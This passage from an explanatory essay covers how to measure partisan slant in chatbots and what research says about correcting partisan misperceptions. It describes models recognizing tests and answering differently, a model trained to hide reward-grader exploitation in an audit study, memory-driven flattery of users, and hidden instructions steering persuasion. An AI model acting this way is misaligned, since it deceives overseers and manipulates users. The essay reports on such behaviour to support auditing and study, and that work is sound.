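The most direct measurement is to ask each version of a model the same questions about both parties and see whether the averages move. The number of answers a tester needs depends on the size of the shift (δ) and the standard deviation of the answers (s):

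n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / δ)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. If s is 1 and δ is 0.2, then

n = 2 × 7.84 × 25 = 392

The tester therefore needs about 392 independent answers from each version, old and new. Even a 0.2-point shift matters, because lowering the estimate for conservatives by that much would make the 0.57-point gap between liberals and conservatives on the relevance of harm look a third wider.

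Other goals require more answers:

| Shift to detect | Answers needed per version |
|---|---|
| 0.2 points in one party's average | 392 |
| 0.1 points in one party's average | 1,568 |
| 0.2 points in the gap between two parties | 1,568 (784 per party) |
| 0.2 points in any of ten averages (five moral foundations, two parties) | about 6,660 (666 per average) |

The last row uses a stricter threshold for each average because the usual 5% would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm across the ten tests, even if nothing had changed. This assumes the tests are independent.

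The word "independent" matters more than the formula. Some models, such as Llama 2 70B, nearly always repeat the same reply, so asking one of them the same question 392 times would add almost nothing. Varying the wording helps, but answers to the same wording still resemble one another. Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a question, collects 20 answers to each, and finds a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same version. The 400 answers are then worth

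400 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 38

independent ones. The tester would do better to write hundreds of different questions and ask each once.

She needs fewer questions if she asks both versions the same ones and compares their answers in pairs. If the paired answers have a correlation of 0.8, she needs only about 80 questions instead of 392, because most of the variation comes from the questions and cancels out. Even a few thousand short answers cost little. The hard part is writing enough good questions and getting recent survey results to compare the answers with.

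A statistically clear shift doesn't show that anyone caused it deliberately. In Shor and colleagues' tests, for example, Gemini 3 Flash was less accurate about the parties than Gemini 2.0 Flash, and nothing suggests that Google wanted this. Companies update their models often, so testers would see many innocent shifts. A shift would be more suspicious if it affected only one party or appeared without an announced new model. Someone could also spread a change over many updates to keep each step small. Detecting a step of 0.05 points would take about 6,300 answers per version, so testers should also compare each new version with an old one and with the survey.

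A chatbot may also adapt its answers to what it knows about the user, so a tester with a new account might not see what a long-time user with liberal opinions sees. She could create accounts with different histories, but she would need a separate sample for each type of user. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* warns that even its ordinary audits may give different results when others repeat them, because answers vary with the date, subscription, location and language.

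Models can sometimes also recognize a test. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is well known and probably appears many times in a model's training data, so the model might give textbook answers to the questionnaire and slanted answers to users. A company could arrange this deliberately, as Volkswagen did with diesel engines whose software recognized emissions tests. Testers should therefore mix in questions that real users ask, such as a request for help understanding a Republican father-in-law, and score what the replies emphasize. This takes more work, and a model used to score the replies may also have stereotypes.

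### Published instructions and federal rules

Outsiders can check system prompts for slanted instructions if companies publish them, as xAI promised to do in May 2025. They can also run the same model with an old prompt and a new one, as the Times did. If everything else stays the same, any systematic difference in the answers must come from the prompt. This test therefore separates prompt changes from ordinary model updates better than a survey of each version can.

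A published prompt reveals nothing about training, and outsiders usually can't confirm that it is the one in use. The unauthorized change in May got past xAI's review, so a similar one might never appear in the public copy. Companies often add information about the user to the prompt, which the public copy would not include. Finally, a harmless-looking instruction such as "Be concise and focus on what makes each group distinctive" calls for the kind of description that exaggerates party differences.

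The US government requires some disclosure from companies that sell it language models. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, from July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only models that are politically neutral and that answer factual questions truthfully. To meet the neutrality requirement, developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can meet this requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or evaluation results.

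That rule comes close to prohibiting covert manipulation, since it covers changes that are deliberate and hidden. But it applies to federal contracts, not to the chatbots the public uses, and intent is hard to prove. The order also doesn't set a test for neutrality. An agency could ask vendors to report how far their models' estimates for both parties are from recent survey results, which would catch errors whether or not they were intended. Without a standard like this, officials have to judge neutrality themselves, which gives a company that wants contracts a reason to make its model describe the officials' party favorably.

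### Audits for hidden aims

An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for the objective behind its answers. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, tested whether this works. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers and to hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only chat with the model and had no access to its internals or training data, did not. Journalists, academics and most regulators usually have the same limited access as the fourth team.

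Such an audit also covers only one version of a model, and the company may release the next version before the auditors finish. The audit can miss anything the company adds afterward, such as a system prompt or a memory of the user. A model may also behave better than usual if it detects the audit, although this is less of a problem when auditors examine its internal activity than when they use a questionnaire.

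A more basic problem with looking for hidden aims is that a model someone has trained to underestimate conservatives' concern for harm doesn't need to have any. It could be trying to answer honestly and be wrong, like the models that Slocum and colleagues trained to get cake recipes wrong. Asking it to confess would reveal nothing, and a probe for dishonesty would probably find none. The intention would belong to the people who chose the training documents, so auditors would have to examine those documents, the instructions given to the people and models that graded its answers, and the record of who approved them.

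## Whether users adopt a slanted model's account

How much a slanted description of Republicans matters depends partly on how many people see it. Estimates of the share of American adults who use chatbots for election information run from 8% to 40%, probably in large part because surveys ask different questions. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% were using chatbots for information about that year's elections, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) cites the 40% estimate from a report by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. That figure covers adults who have used AI for election-related information, which could include people who did so only once or for past elections.

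Broader questions produce higher figures. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% sometimes do. Counting occasional use also raises the figures. According to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 9% of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes in August 2025, or 25% including those who did so rarely.

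U.S. adults who used AI chatbots for election information mostly wanted facts. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 76% of these users looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked claims they had heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate. Adults under 50 were almost three times as likely as older adults to use chatbots this way (11% versus 4%).

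Politics is also a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. Anthropic analyzed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from late September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. None of these figures measures how many people ask what Democrats or Republicans value. They may also leave out people who read AI summaries in search results, which 65% of Americans say they see at least sometimes.

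### Answers that lean toward the user

Two people who ask the same chatbot the same political question can get different answers, because some chatbots use stored information about each user. The Algorithms+Elections Project, based at Princeton, measured this with 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine in the last four days before the 2026 midterms. Participants installed a browser extension that asked political questions through their own accounts, each twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI then scored the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (best for the Democrats) to +3 (best for the Republicans). The models weren't told which answers had used memory.

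ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers needed to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation:

memory effect = average difference between answers with and without memory − average difference between two answers with the same setting

The result was 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers slightly toward the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. If we picked one answer with memory and one without at random, the answer with memory would favor the user's party more about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if memory had no effect.

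The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasized, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. One was written for a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy. The judges rated it −3, compared with 0 for an answer to the same question with memory off.

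These results are preliminary and, according to the project, may change. The sample is small, and the judges are language models. ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off, so the comparison could miss some personalization. The audit's questions were about candidates, the administration and local news, not about what either party's supporters value.

Answers moved toward the Democratic side for Democrats and toward the Republican side for Republicans, which is not evidence that OpenAI wanted to influence anyone. The pattern fits a simpler explanation, that the chatbot was telling people what they wanted to hear. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a voter in West Virginia who discussed his ballot with ChatGPT for hours and called it "a people pleaser". Rafael Batista, who studies the social effects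 of AI, told NPR that a chatbot may select information that reinforces the user's leaning, so that people leave "more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world".

A user who sees only the answers she gets could easily mistake flattery for covert manipulation. If a Democrat gets a harsh account of Republicans, she can't tell whether the company slanted the model or the model was agreeing with her. Comparing the answers given to users from both parties would help, because flattery should make the account of Republicans harsher for Democrats and kinder for Republicans, while a slant that the company applied to everyone would make it harsher for both. The comparison isn't conclusive, since a company could deliberately slant answers only for certain users. The effect on the Democrat is the same either way, because she is told that her exaggerated picture of Republicans is right.

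### Conversations with slanted models

In experiments, people often move toward a slanted model's position after talking with it. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. The researchers told participants only that they would use AI language models. Hidden instructions made the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, argue from a liberal or a conservative position or stay neutral.

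In one task, participants learned about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Democrats who used the conservative model ended up more conservative on these topics than Democrats who used the neutral one. Republicans who used the liberal model became less supportive of policies that conservatives favor, but no more supportive of policies that liberals favor. The neutral model had already moved people to the left on the policies that liberals favor.

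In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They made a first allocation, discussed it with the model, and then made a final one. The table shows the average change in percentage points for people whose model leaned against their party.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
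| Republicans with the liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

All of these changes except the last are statistically significant. The slanted models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but emphasized different things. The conservative model, for example, focused more on security. A slanted description of a party could work the same way. The budget task encouraged influence, though, since nearly half of the participants asked the model for its opinion.

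It is less clear whether a model influences people when nobody has told it to take a side. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), five exchanges with models that leaned toward Joe Biden moved participants toward him. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment that found no such effect. In it, 1,523 Americans discussed proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes with models for three minutes each. For each topic, the researchers chose the most liberal and the most conservative of the models they had measured. They instructed some of these models to argue for their side and told others only to stay on topic.

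Models instructed to argue shifted people's stances by 10.6 percentage points more than models without those instructions. Without them, the estimated effect was −0.2 points, with a margin of error narrow enough to rule out an effect of the size the researchers had decided in advance would matter. One possible reason these results differ from those of *Hidden Persuaders* is that the models in that study consistently expressed pro-Biden views, while a model that leans left on a questionnaire may still explain a tax proposal evenly.

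Each of these experiments arranged a conversation that might not happen in everyday life, and measured people's views right after it. Kobi Hackenburg's team, whose 2025 paper was one of several that year to find chatbots persuasive, found that long conversations packed with information changed the most minds. But the team said it was unclear whether people would choose to have such conversations outside a survey.

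### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a concealed slant in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built their own chatbot platform and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fit naturally and at most once per conversation. Other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

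| Type of persuasion | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden arguments | 0.034 |
| One open argument | 0.36 |

On a yes-or-no version of one question, the hidden arguments moved about 1% of people and the open one 21%.

Many participants never saw the hidden arguments. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. To estimate the effect on people who did receive the arguments, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the increase in the share of people who had heard the assigned side at least once, which was 51 percentage points:

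0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity can't fully explain the difference. The hidden arguments were also much shorter. Their median length was 54 words in conversations that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Some participants seem to have noticed the slant. Those with the altered chatbot rated it slightly higher on "trying to persuade" them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, they trusted their chatbot as much as other participants did and used it about as much during the study.

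The chatbot in this experiment had to work basic income into conversations about other subjects, whereas a chatbot asked about Republicans can slant its whole answer without changing the subject. A smaller test on the same platform is therefore a better guide to how a false picture of Republicans would affect users. In the third week, before the main experiment began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favorably to some participants and to give others a balanced account. The favorable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

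If one user in ten had such a conversation about Republicans, an effect of that size would move the average belief among all users by only about 0.017 standard deviations. Those who had the conversation could still come away with a noticeably worse picture of Republicans.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income because most Americans have no firm opinion about it, and expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, which could have made them more careful than ordinary users. On the other hand, the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train a model to be more persuasive.

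### When people know about the bias

A warning makes people harder to persuade, but only if it says that the chatbot is biased against their side. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans who held a common misconception about economics, such as that rent control increases the supply of affordable housing, discussed it with ChatGPT. The chatbot had instructions to argue truthfully for the view that most economists hold. Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

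| Information before the conversation | Drop in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| ChatGPT's training data favor the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus its chief executive's ties to the other party | 0.86 |

The fourth screen, which warned that AI can be biased but not in which direction, had no detectable effect. The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. People who saw it wrote more and argued more with the chatbot.

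Disclosing a model's slant would reduce its influence, but would not remove most of it, since people who saw the strongest warning still moved 72% as far as those who saw none. The usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes probably does little, because it resembles the general warning that didn't work.

Fisher's experiment seems to conflict with this. About 54% of the participants who used a slanted model recognized its bias, and the researchers found no sign that recognizing it protected them. This evidence is weaker than DiGiuseppe and Robison's, because they assigned their warnings at random, while the participants who noticed bias in Fisher's experiment may have received more slanted answers. Fisher's groups were also small. The timing differed too, because DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants expected bias from the start, while Fisher's had to discover it during or after the conversation.

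We can learn little from either experiment about a slant that users would welcome. DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people about bias against their own party. Many Democrats would not mind a chatbot that makes Republicans seem less compassionate, and learning of this bias might not make them more skeptical. They might even take the warning as an attack on a source that agrees with them.

Warnings can also discredit an accurate chatbot. The chatbot in this experiment argued for the consensus among economists, and people who saw the warning kept more of their misconceptions. A politician who wanted supporters to keep an exaggerated view of the other party could tell them that chatbots favor that party, without altering any model.

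### Opinions about issues and beliefs about people

All of these experiments measured what people think about policies, budgets or candidates. A slanted description would change what people think a party's supporters value, which none of the experiments measured. Experiments with bots that speak for a party come closer to measuring this.

Beliefs about partisans may be easier to change than opinions on policy. A user may have argued about gun control for years, but she has probably never considered what score Republicans would give to compassion. She is also asking for a fact, so she has little reason to dispute the answer. The finding that models without instructions didn't shift opinions is therefore not very reassuring about ordinary exaggeration. Changing users' minds about a policy is probably harder than getting them to accept a number that wrongly places Republicans at the far end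 of a scale.

Users should also resist a slant less when it fits their stereotype of the other party. Aldahoul and colleagues found that people changed their views less when a model argued against their own party, and an unflattering account of the other party doesn't argue against the user's own.

However, people who already hold a caricature have less room to move toward it. In Fisher's data, the conservative model had no clear effect on Republicans' views of conservative policies, probably because most of them agreed already. A slanted chatbot might even make people's beliefs more accurate. Suppose that a user starts with the average guess that Graham and colleagues recorded for conservatives and the relevance of harm (2.46, against a true 3.43) and moves a third of the way toward whatever figure a chatbot gives her:

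| Chatbot | Its figure | Her new guess | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.46 | 0.97 |
| Slanted by half a point | 2.93 | 2.62 | 0.81 |
| Accurate | 3.43 | 2.78 | 0.65 |

The slanted chatbot leaves her better informed, but it improves her beliefs only half as much as an accurate one would. Comparing her beliefs before and after the conversation would show that the chatbot had helped. Researchers would find the harm only by comparing people who used the slanted chatbot with people who used an accurate one.

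The best available basis for a rough estimate of the effect's size is the social media test. If guesses about conservatives have a standard deviation of about one point on the questionnaire's scale, an effect of 0.168 standard deviations would be about a sixth of a point, and roughly a tenth of a point might remain after three weeks. That would be small compared with the error of nearly a full point that people already make. But this estimate comes from one directed task, and someone who often asks the same chatbot about politics would hear the slanted account many times. The eight-week experiment found no clear sign that effects build up with repetition, though each participant heard only a few brief arguments.

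## What happens when people learn what the other party thinks

People who learn that they have exaggerated the other party's extremism usually correct their estimates. In some experiments they also become less willing to support violence or undemocratic acts by their own side, at least for a while. They don't reliably come to like the other party more. Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys of Americans in which researchers, not chatbots, supplied the correct figures.

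Researchers expect a correction to give people a more accurate picture of their opponents, which makes them feel less threatened and then less hostile. According to *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a review of the research, people who think their opponents would use violence to win conclude that those opponents are violent or callous and dislike them for it, so correcting that belief could reduce the dislike.

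Druckman (2022), in *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy*, makes a different argument about democracy. Voters stop their own leaders from breaking the rules partly because they expect the other side's voters to do the same. A Democrat who thinks Republicans will let their leaders ignore court rulings has little reason to restrain Democratic leaders. We can write her reasoning as an inequality. She tolerates rule-breaking by her own side if

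p × L > C

where p is the chance, in her view, that Republicans will break the rules, L is what she would lose if only Republicans broke them, and C is how much she minds her own side doing it. If L is 10 and C is 4, she tolerates it whenever p is above 40%. A correction that lowers p from 70% to 20% changes her mind. One that lowers it from 90% to 50% doesn't, although it makes her beliefs much more accurate.

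This argument does not require her to like Republicans. It is therefore consistent with the finding that the same correction affects warmth toward the other party, support for undemocratic acts and support for violence differently.

### Beliefs and perceived threat

Corrections clearly change what people say about the other party in the short run. Ahler and Sood ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk in 2014, with 1,036 and 821 people. Some participants guessed what share of the other party belonged to four groups, such as union members or people who earn over $250,000, and then learned the true shares. Others guessed but weren't told the true shares, and a control group answered these questions only at the end. In the second experiment, the average error of those who learned the true shares fell from 27.7 percentage points to 6.1 by the end of the survey.

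Participants who learned the true shares also saw their opponents as less extreme. In the first experiment, they placed the typical member of the other party at the far end of a policy scale 29% of the time, compared with 35% for partisans in the control group. The ends of these scales were well outside normal politics. On taxes, for example, the left end was a national maximum income.

There is less evidence about threat itself. *Reducing explicit blatant dehumanization by correcting exaggerated meta perceptions* describes an experiment by Lees and Cikara in which partisans learned that the other side judged their party's actions less harshly than they had thought. After learning this, the partisans saw their opponents as less obstructionist. According to Druckman, another team tried a similar correction in 26 countries and it worked in 25, so the effect isn't limited to the United States.

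Corrected beliefs may not last. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024) surveyed 9,810 American partisans repeatedly over a year for *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*. According to *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024), a person's estimate of the other party's support for violence or undemocratic practices often moved by 16 to 23 points between surveys, while hostility stayed fairly stable. Dias and colleagues conclude that people hold these beliefs too weakly for them to be an important cause of hostility, and that for many people, ordinary changes over a month would be larger than the effect of any correction.

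The first conclusion doesn't quite follow, because someone can be sure that Republicans are dangerous without knowing whether that means 45 or 65 on a scale from 0 to 100. Her number would vary while her general impression stayed the same. In that case, correcting the number may not correct the impression.

### Warmth toward the other party

In Ahler and Sood's first experiment, participants who learned the true shares rated the other party 6.4 points warmer than the control group did, on a scale of 0 to 100. However, their ratings differed by only 1.5 points from those of participants who just guessed the shares. That difference could easily be chance, so the experiment isn't good evidence that corrections make people warmer toward the other party.

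Ahler and Sood suggest that guessing mildly corrects people's beliefs. Someone who has to write down what percentage of Democrats are gay may notice that her impression of the party implies an absurdly high number. That's plausible, but the experiment can't show it, because it didn't measure the control group's beliefs before the group rated the other party. In the second experiment, the correction reduced participants' discomfort with having opponents in roles such as relative or colleague by 2.5 points, though the margin of error extended to no effect.

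Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024) ran the largest comparison, reported in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They asked academics and activists for ideas, received 252, and tested 25 on 32,059 Democrats and Republicans. To measure animosity, they combined a feeling thermometer with a game in which participants divided 50 cents with a stranger from the other party. People who received no treatment gave away 17.6 cents on average.

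The table shows five of the treatments. The numbers are changes in points on 0-to-100 scales, and "lower" and "higher" mark other statistically significant changes.

| What participants saw | Animosity | Support for undemocratic practices | Support for violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few opponents support undemocratic acts | Lower | −5.76 | −1.62 |
| A video of partisans learning that they had exaggerated the divide | Lower | −2.24 | −2.79 |
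| What opponents would refuse to accept in order to win an election | Lower | Higher | No clear change |
| How much the parties overlap on eight policies | −3.43 | No clear change | No clear change |
| An explanation of moral foundations theory | −5.14 | No clear change | No clear change |

Twenty-three of the 25 treatments reduced animosity, so corrections weren't unusual in doing so. The most effective treatment was a video of British people with opposing politics getting along, which reduced animosity by 10.5 points, about three times as much as the information about policy overlap. However, a correction had the largest effect of the 25 treatments on support for undemocratic practices.

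None of the five gave people survey figures about the other side's values. The closest was the explanation of moral foundations theory, in which participants were told that everyone shares the same six foundations but applies them differently to different issues. Its effect suggests that people warm to opponents they see as moral, but it doesn't show whether learning conservatives' actual scores on compassion would have the same effect.

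Voelkel and colleagues found that the treatments that most reduced partisan animosity were often not the ones that most reduced support for undemocratic practices, as they should have been if dislike drove that support. The correlation between the two effects was 0.25, while the experts they surveyed had predicted about 0.5. For animosity and support for violence, it was −0.02. *Uncommon and nonpartisan* similarly finds only a weak and inconsistent relationship between animosity and support for undemocratic practices in survey data. On some questions, such as closing polling stations in the other party's areas, the people with the least polarized feelings were the most supportive.

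Animosity still matters for elections. In the megastudy, treatments that reduced it also tended to make people less willing to vote for candidates of their own party who had violated democratic principles.

### Support for violence and undemocratic acts

Corrections have worked best on support for violence and undemocratic acts. *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) reports a series of studies with 4,741 people in total. In the experiments, participants guessed how the average member of the other party would answer questions about political violence, saw the real average next to their guess, and then gave their own answers. The correction reduced support for violence by 34% in one experiment and willingness to engage in it by 44% in another. About a month later, corrected participants in the second experiment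 were still less willing to engage in violence than the control group.

People became less willing to fight their opponents, and the effect was largest for those who had been most wrong about what their opponents think, as we would expect if the belief matters. But the first of these experiments included only strong partisans, and neither changed affective polarization (how much people dislike the other party), according to a summary by the Polarization Research Lab.

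Braley's team found a similar result for undemocratic acts. Druckman reports that participants reduced their own support for such acts by about 25% after learning how few of the seven their opponents would take.

Druckman tested whether such effects hold when someone disputes good news about the other party, as usually happens in real politics. In July 2022, he gave 1,384 partisans one of four versions of a survey. One group saw no correction, and another saw the real averages. A third saw the averages with a note that polls can be unreliable and had done badly in the 2020 election. The fourth saw the averages with unflattering evidence about the other party. Democrats, for instance, read that most Republicans thought the January 6 rioters were protecting democracy.

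| Version | Support for violence (0–100) | Support for undemocratic acts (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.86 | 27.86 |
| Correction | 8.95 | 17.99 |
| Correction and note about polls | 14.53 | 26.05 |
| Correction and opposing evidence | 12.84 | 24.38 |

The correction alone reduced support for violence by 40% and support for undemocratic acts by 35%. These are drops of only about 6 and 10 points, because few people supported either to begin with. A short, accurate note about polling removed nearly all of the benefit. The opposing evidence removed about two-thirds of it, and might have removed more if Republicans had read something more alarming than a poll about support for the George Floyd protests.

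Politicians respond to corrections too, though the evidence is weaker. *Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Reduces American Legislators’ Support for Undemocratic Practices* (Druckman, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 531 state legislators, about 8% of those emailed. Legislators who learned what the other party's voters think scored 7.76 on support for undemocratic practices, compared with 11.28 for those who only guessed. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. They also disliked the other party less (59.61 compared with 64.39), but chance would produce that difference about 6% of the time. Both effects became less certain when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble all state legislators. Support for violence was close to zero with or without the correction.

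Most effects on the public fade quickly. Voelkel and colleagues surveyed some participants again after about two weeks. Among treatments that had worked at first, the average effect on animosity had shrunk to 32% of its original size, the effect on support for violence to 53%, and the effect on support for undemocratic practices to 7%.

A short-lived effect could still be useful if it is well timed. Beyond Conflict's *An Emerging Tool in the Polarization Reduction Toolbox* (2025), a guide for people who work on reconciliation, recommends correcting beliefs before opposing groups meet, so that they are more willing to talk. Any lasting effect would then have to come from the conversation.

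### Null results and a partial replication

Some corrections have had no effect on people's own attitudes. *A new study shows how polarization alone is not responsible* (Morris, 2021) describes an early attempt by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. The group corrected people's beliefs about the other party's support for democracy, but illiberal attitudes did not decrease.

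Dias and colleagues present the broadest case against corrections. They reanalyzed 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and found only weak evidence that corrections work. They also ran three experiments, with 2,846 people, in which they changed participants' beliefs about the other party's demographics, policy views and support for undemocratic practices. These changes had no consistent effect on participants' own animosity or their support for violence or undemocratic practices.

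*Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (Markant, Sah and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment whose results fall between these and Druckman's. It used Druckman's survey data and nearly the same questions, but presented the answers as charts. The 483 participants saw either their own guesses alone or their guesses with one of three charts of the other party's answers. The table shows the estimated effect of each chart compared with seeing no data.

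| Chart | Support for violence | Support for undemocratic acts |
|---|---|---|
| Average only | −2.58 | −3.07 |
| Average and the range of the middle 75% | −1.27 | −2.03 |
| Average and a dot for every respondent | −4.26 | −5.72 |

The average alone had less than half the effect on support for violence that it had in Druckman's experiment, and about a third of the effect on support for undemocratic acts. These estimates depend on a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and questions. A standard test showed no overall difference between the groups, but the paper reports identical test results for violence and undemocratic acts, probably because of a copying error. The effects came entirely from people who already expressed some support. The share who rejected every violent act was about the same in all groups, between 40% and 48%.

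The experiments could have different results because of how they measure attitudes. In most of them, participants see a low number on a scale and then answer the same question on the same scale. They might move their answers toward that number, or avoid looking worse than their opponents, without changing their minds. This would explain why effects on undemocratic practices nearly vanish in two weeks. It doesn't explain why people who read Druckman's note about polls hardly changed their answers, even though they saw the same low numbers. Nor does it easily explain why Mernyk's participants were still less willing to engage in violence a month later.

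Based on these results, a correction probably reduces support for undemocratic acts by between 0 and 10 points right after people read it, and by much less a few weeks later.

### How a correction could make things worse

One correction in the megastudy made participants less hostile but more supportive of undemocratic acts by their own side. They had learned that the average opponent would not accept disasters, such as large numbers of COVID-19 deaths, in exchange for a better chance of winning the next election. Three other treatments backfired in the same way, which is more than chance would usually produce.

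Voelkel and colleagues found that different backfires came from different political groups, so there may be no common cause. One conjecture is that people who feel safe see less need for rules that protect them. Telling participants that their own party would dominate American politics also backfired. Druckman's argument assumes that voters want to return their opponents' restraint. Voters who mainly want to win could treat that restraint as an opportunity.

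A correction could also push people toward their own party's position. Schirch and Goldberg describe an experiment by Holder and Bearfield in which people who saw poll results split by party shifted their opinions toward their own party. The experiment used policy polls, but a correction that shows both parties' answers could plausibly have the same effect. A Democrat with doubts about her party's position might drop them after learning that 80% of Democrats support it.

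But learning what one's own party thinks can also reduce hostility, because people exaggerate their own side's views too. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes research by You and Lee, who found that partisans think their own side dislikes the other more than it does. Correcting this belief reduced affective polarization and support for violence. Learning about one's own party is therefore most likely to increase hostility when its members are more united or more extreme than the person had assumed.

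Distrust of the source is common, especially among the people who most need correcting. In the experiment with charts, participants whose guesses were further off were less likely to consider the data trustworthy or representative. Democrats were especially likely to doubt that the figures showed what Republicans really think. None of these experiments shows that distrust makes people more hostile than they were before. Druckman's note about polls returned people to roughly where they would have been without a correction.

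Few of Druckman's participants learned that the other party was worse than they had thought, because almost everyone overestimated its support for violence and undemocratic acts. Dias and colleagues tested a similar case by showing people false statistics that made the other party look worse than they expected. Participants accepted the figures, but their animosity and their support for violence and undemocratic practices didn't change.

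If beliefs about opponents have as little influence on hostility as that result suggests, slanted chatbots are less of a worry, but making chatbots more accurate won't reduce hostility much either. If the experiments in which corrections work are right instead, false and alarming figures should do some damage.

Reassurance could also hide a real threat. A party's average support for violence could be 10 out of 100 because every member is at 10, or because a tenth of them are at 100 and the rest are at zero. The second party would be far more dangerous, but a correction that reports only the average would be the same for both. According to Markant and colleagues, Mernyk's team found that roughly 5% to 10% of each party expressed some willingness to engage in political violence.

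Reassured people might become less careful, though this is conjecture. Showing them the extreme minority seems to be an easy remedy, since the chart with a dot for every respondent did this and still had the largest effect. However, it didn't make people's beliefs about that minority accurate. Across the three charts, participants later overestimated the share of opponents who supported violence by about 21 percentage points.

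### Real disagreement and the conduct of leaders

Correcting people's beliefs about the other party can only remove the hostility that comes from misconceptions. Homola, Rogowski and colleagues (2022), in *Through the ideology of the beholder*, argue that much of the hostility comes from disagreement. In December 2016, they described a new neighbor to about 1,500 Americans and asked questions such as whether the respondents would like to befriend, hire or date this person. Saying only that the neighbor belonged to the other party made little difference. When the description also included strong political views, respondents were clearly less interested.

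The views in this experiment were closer to caricature than to ordinary disagreement. The Republican neighbor believed that humans and dinosaurs had lived at the same time, and the Democratic neighbor believed that everyone should drive an electric car. Someone who thinks most Republicans are like this neighbor is mistaken, and correcting the mistake should reduce their hostility. The experiment supports the idea that perceived extremity causes hostility, but it doesn't measure how much of the extremity people perceive is real.

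As a rough estimate from survey data, perfectly accurate beliefs would shrink the gap people imagine between the parties by about 30% on the policy scales from the American National Election Studies and by about 60% on the moral questionnaire, where Graham's participants exaggerated more. If hostility depended on the size of the imagined gap, correcting beliefs about values would reduce it more than correcting beliefs about policy. None of these experiments tested that, and the effects of policy corrections give little reason to expect a large change.

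People may also judge a party by its leaders. *Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy* suggests that Democrats had reason to suspect that some Republican voters share the attitudes of politicians who undermine democratic principles, after they saw Republicans storm the Capitol and then saw Republican voters support such politicians. Voelkel and colleagues note that nearly 300 candidates who denied or questioned the 2020 result won Republican nominations in 2022, and more than 170 of them took office.

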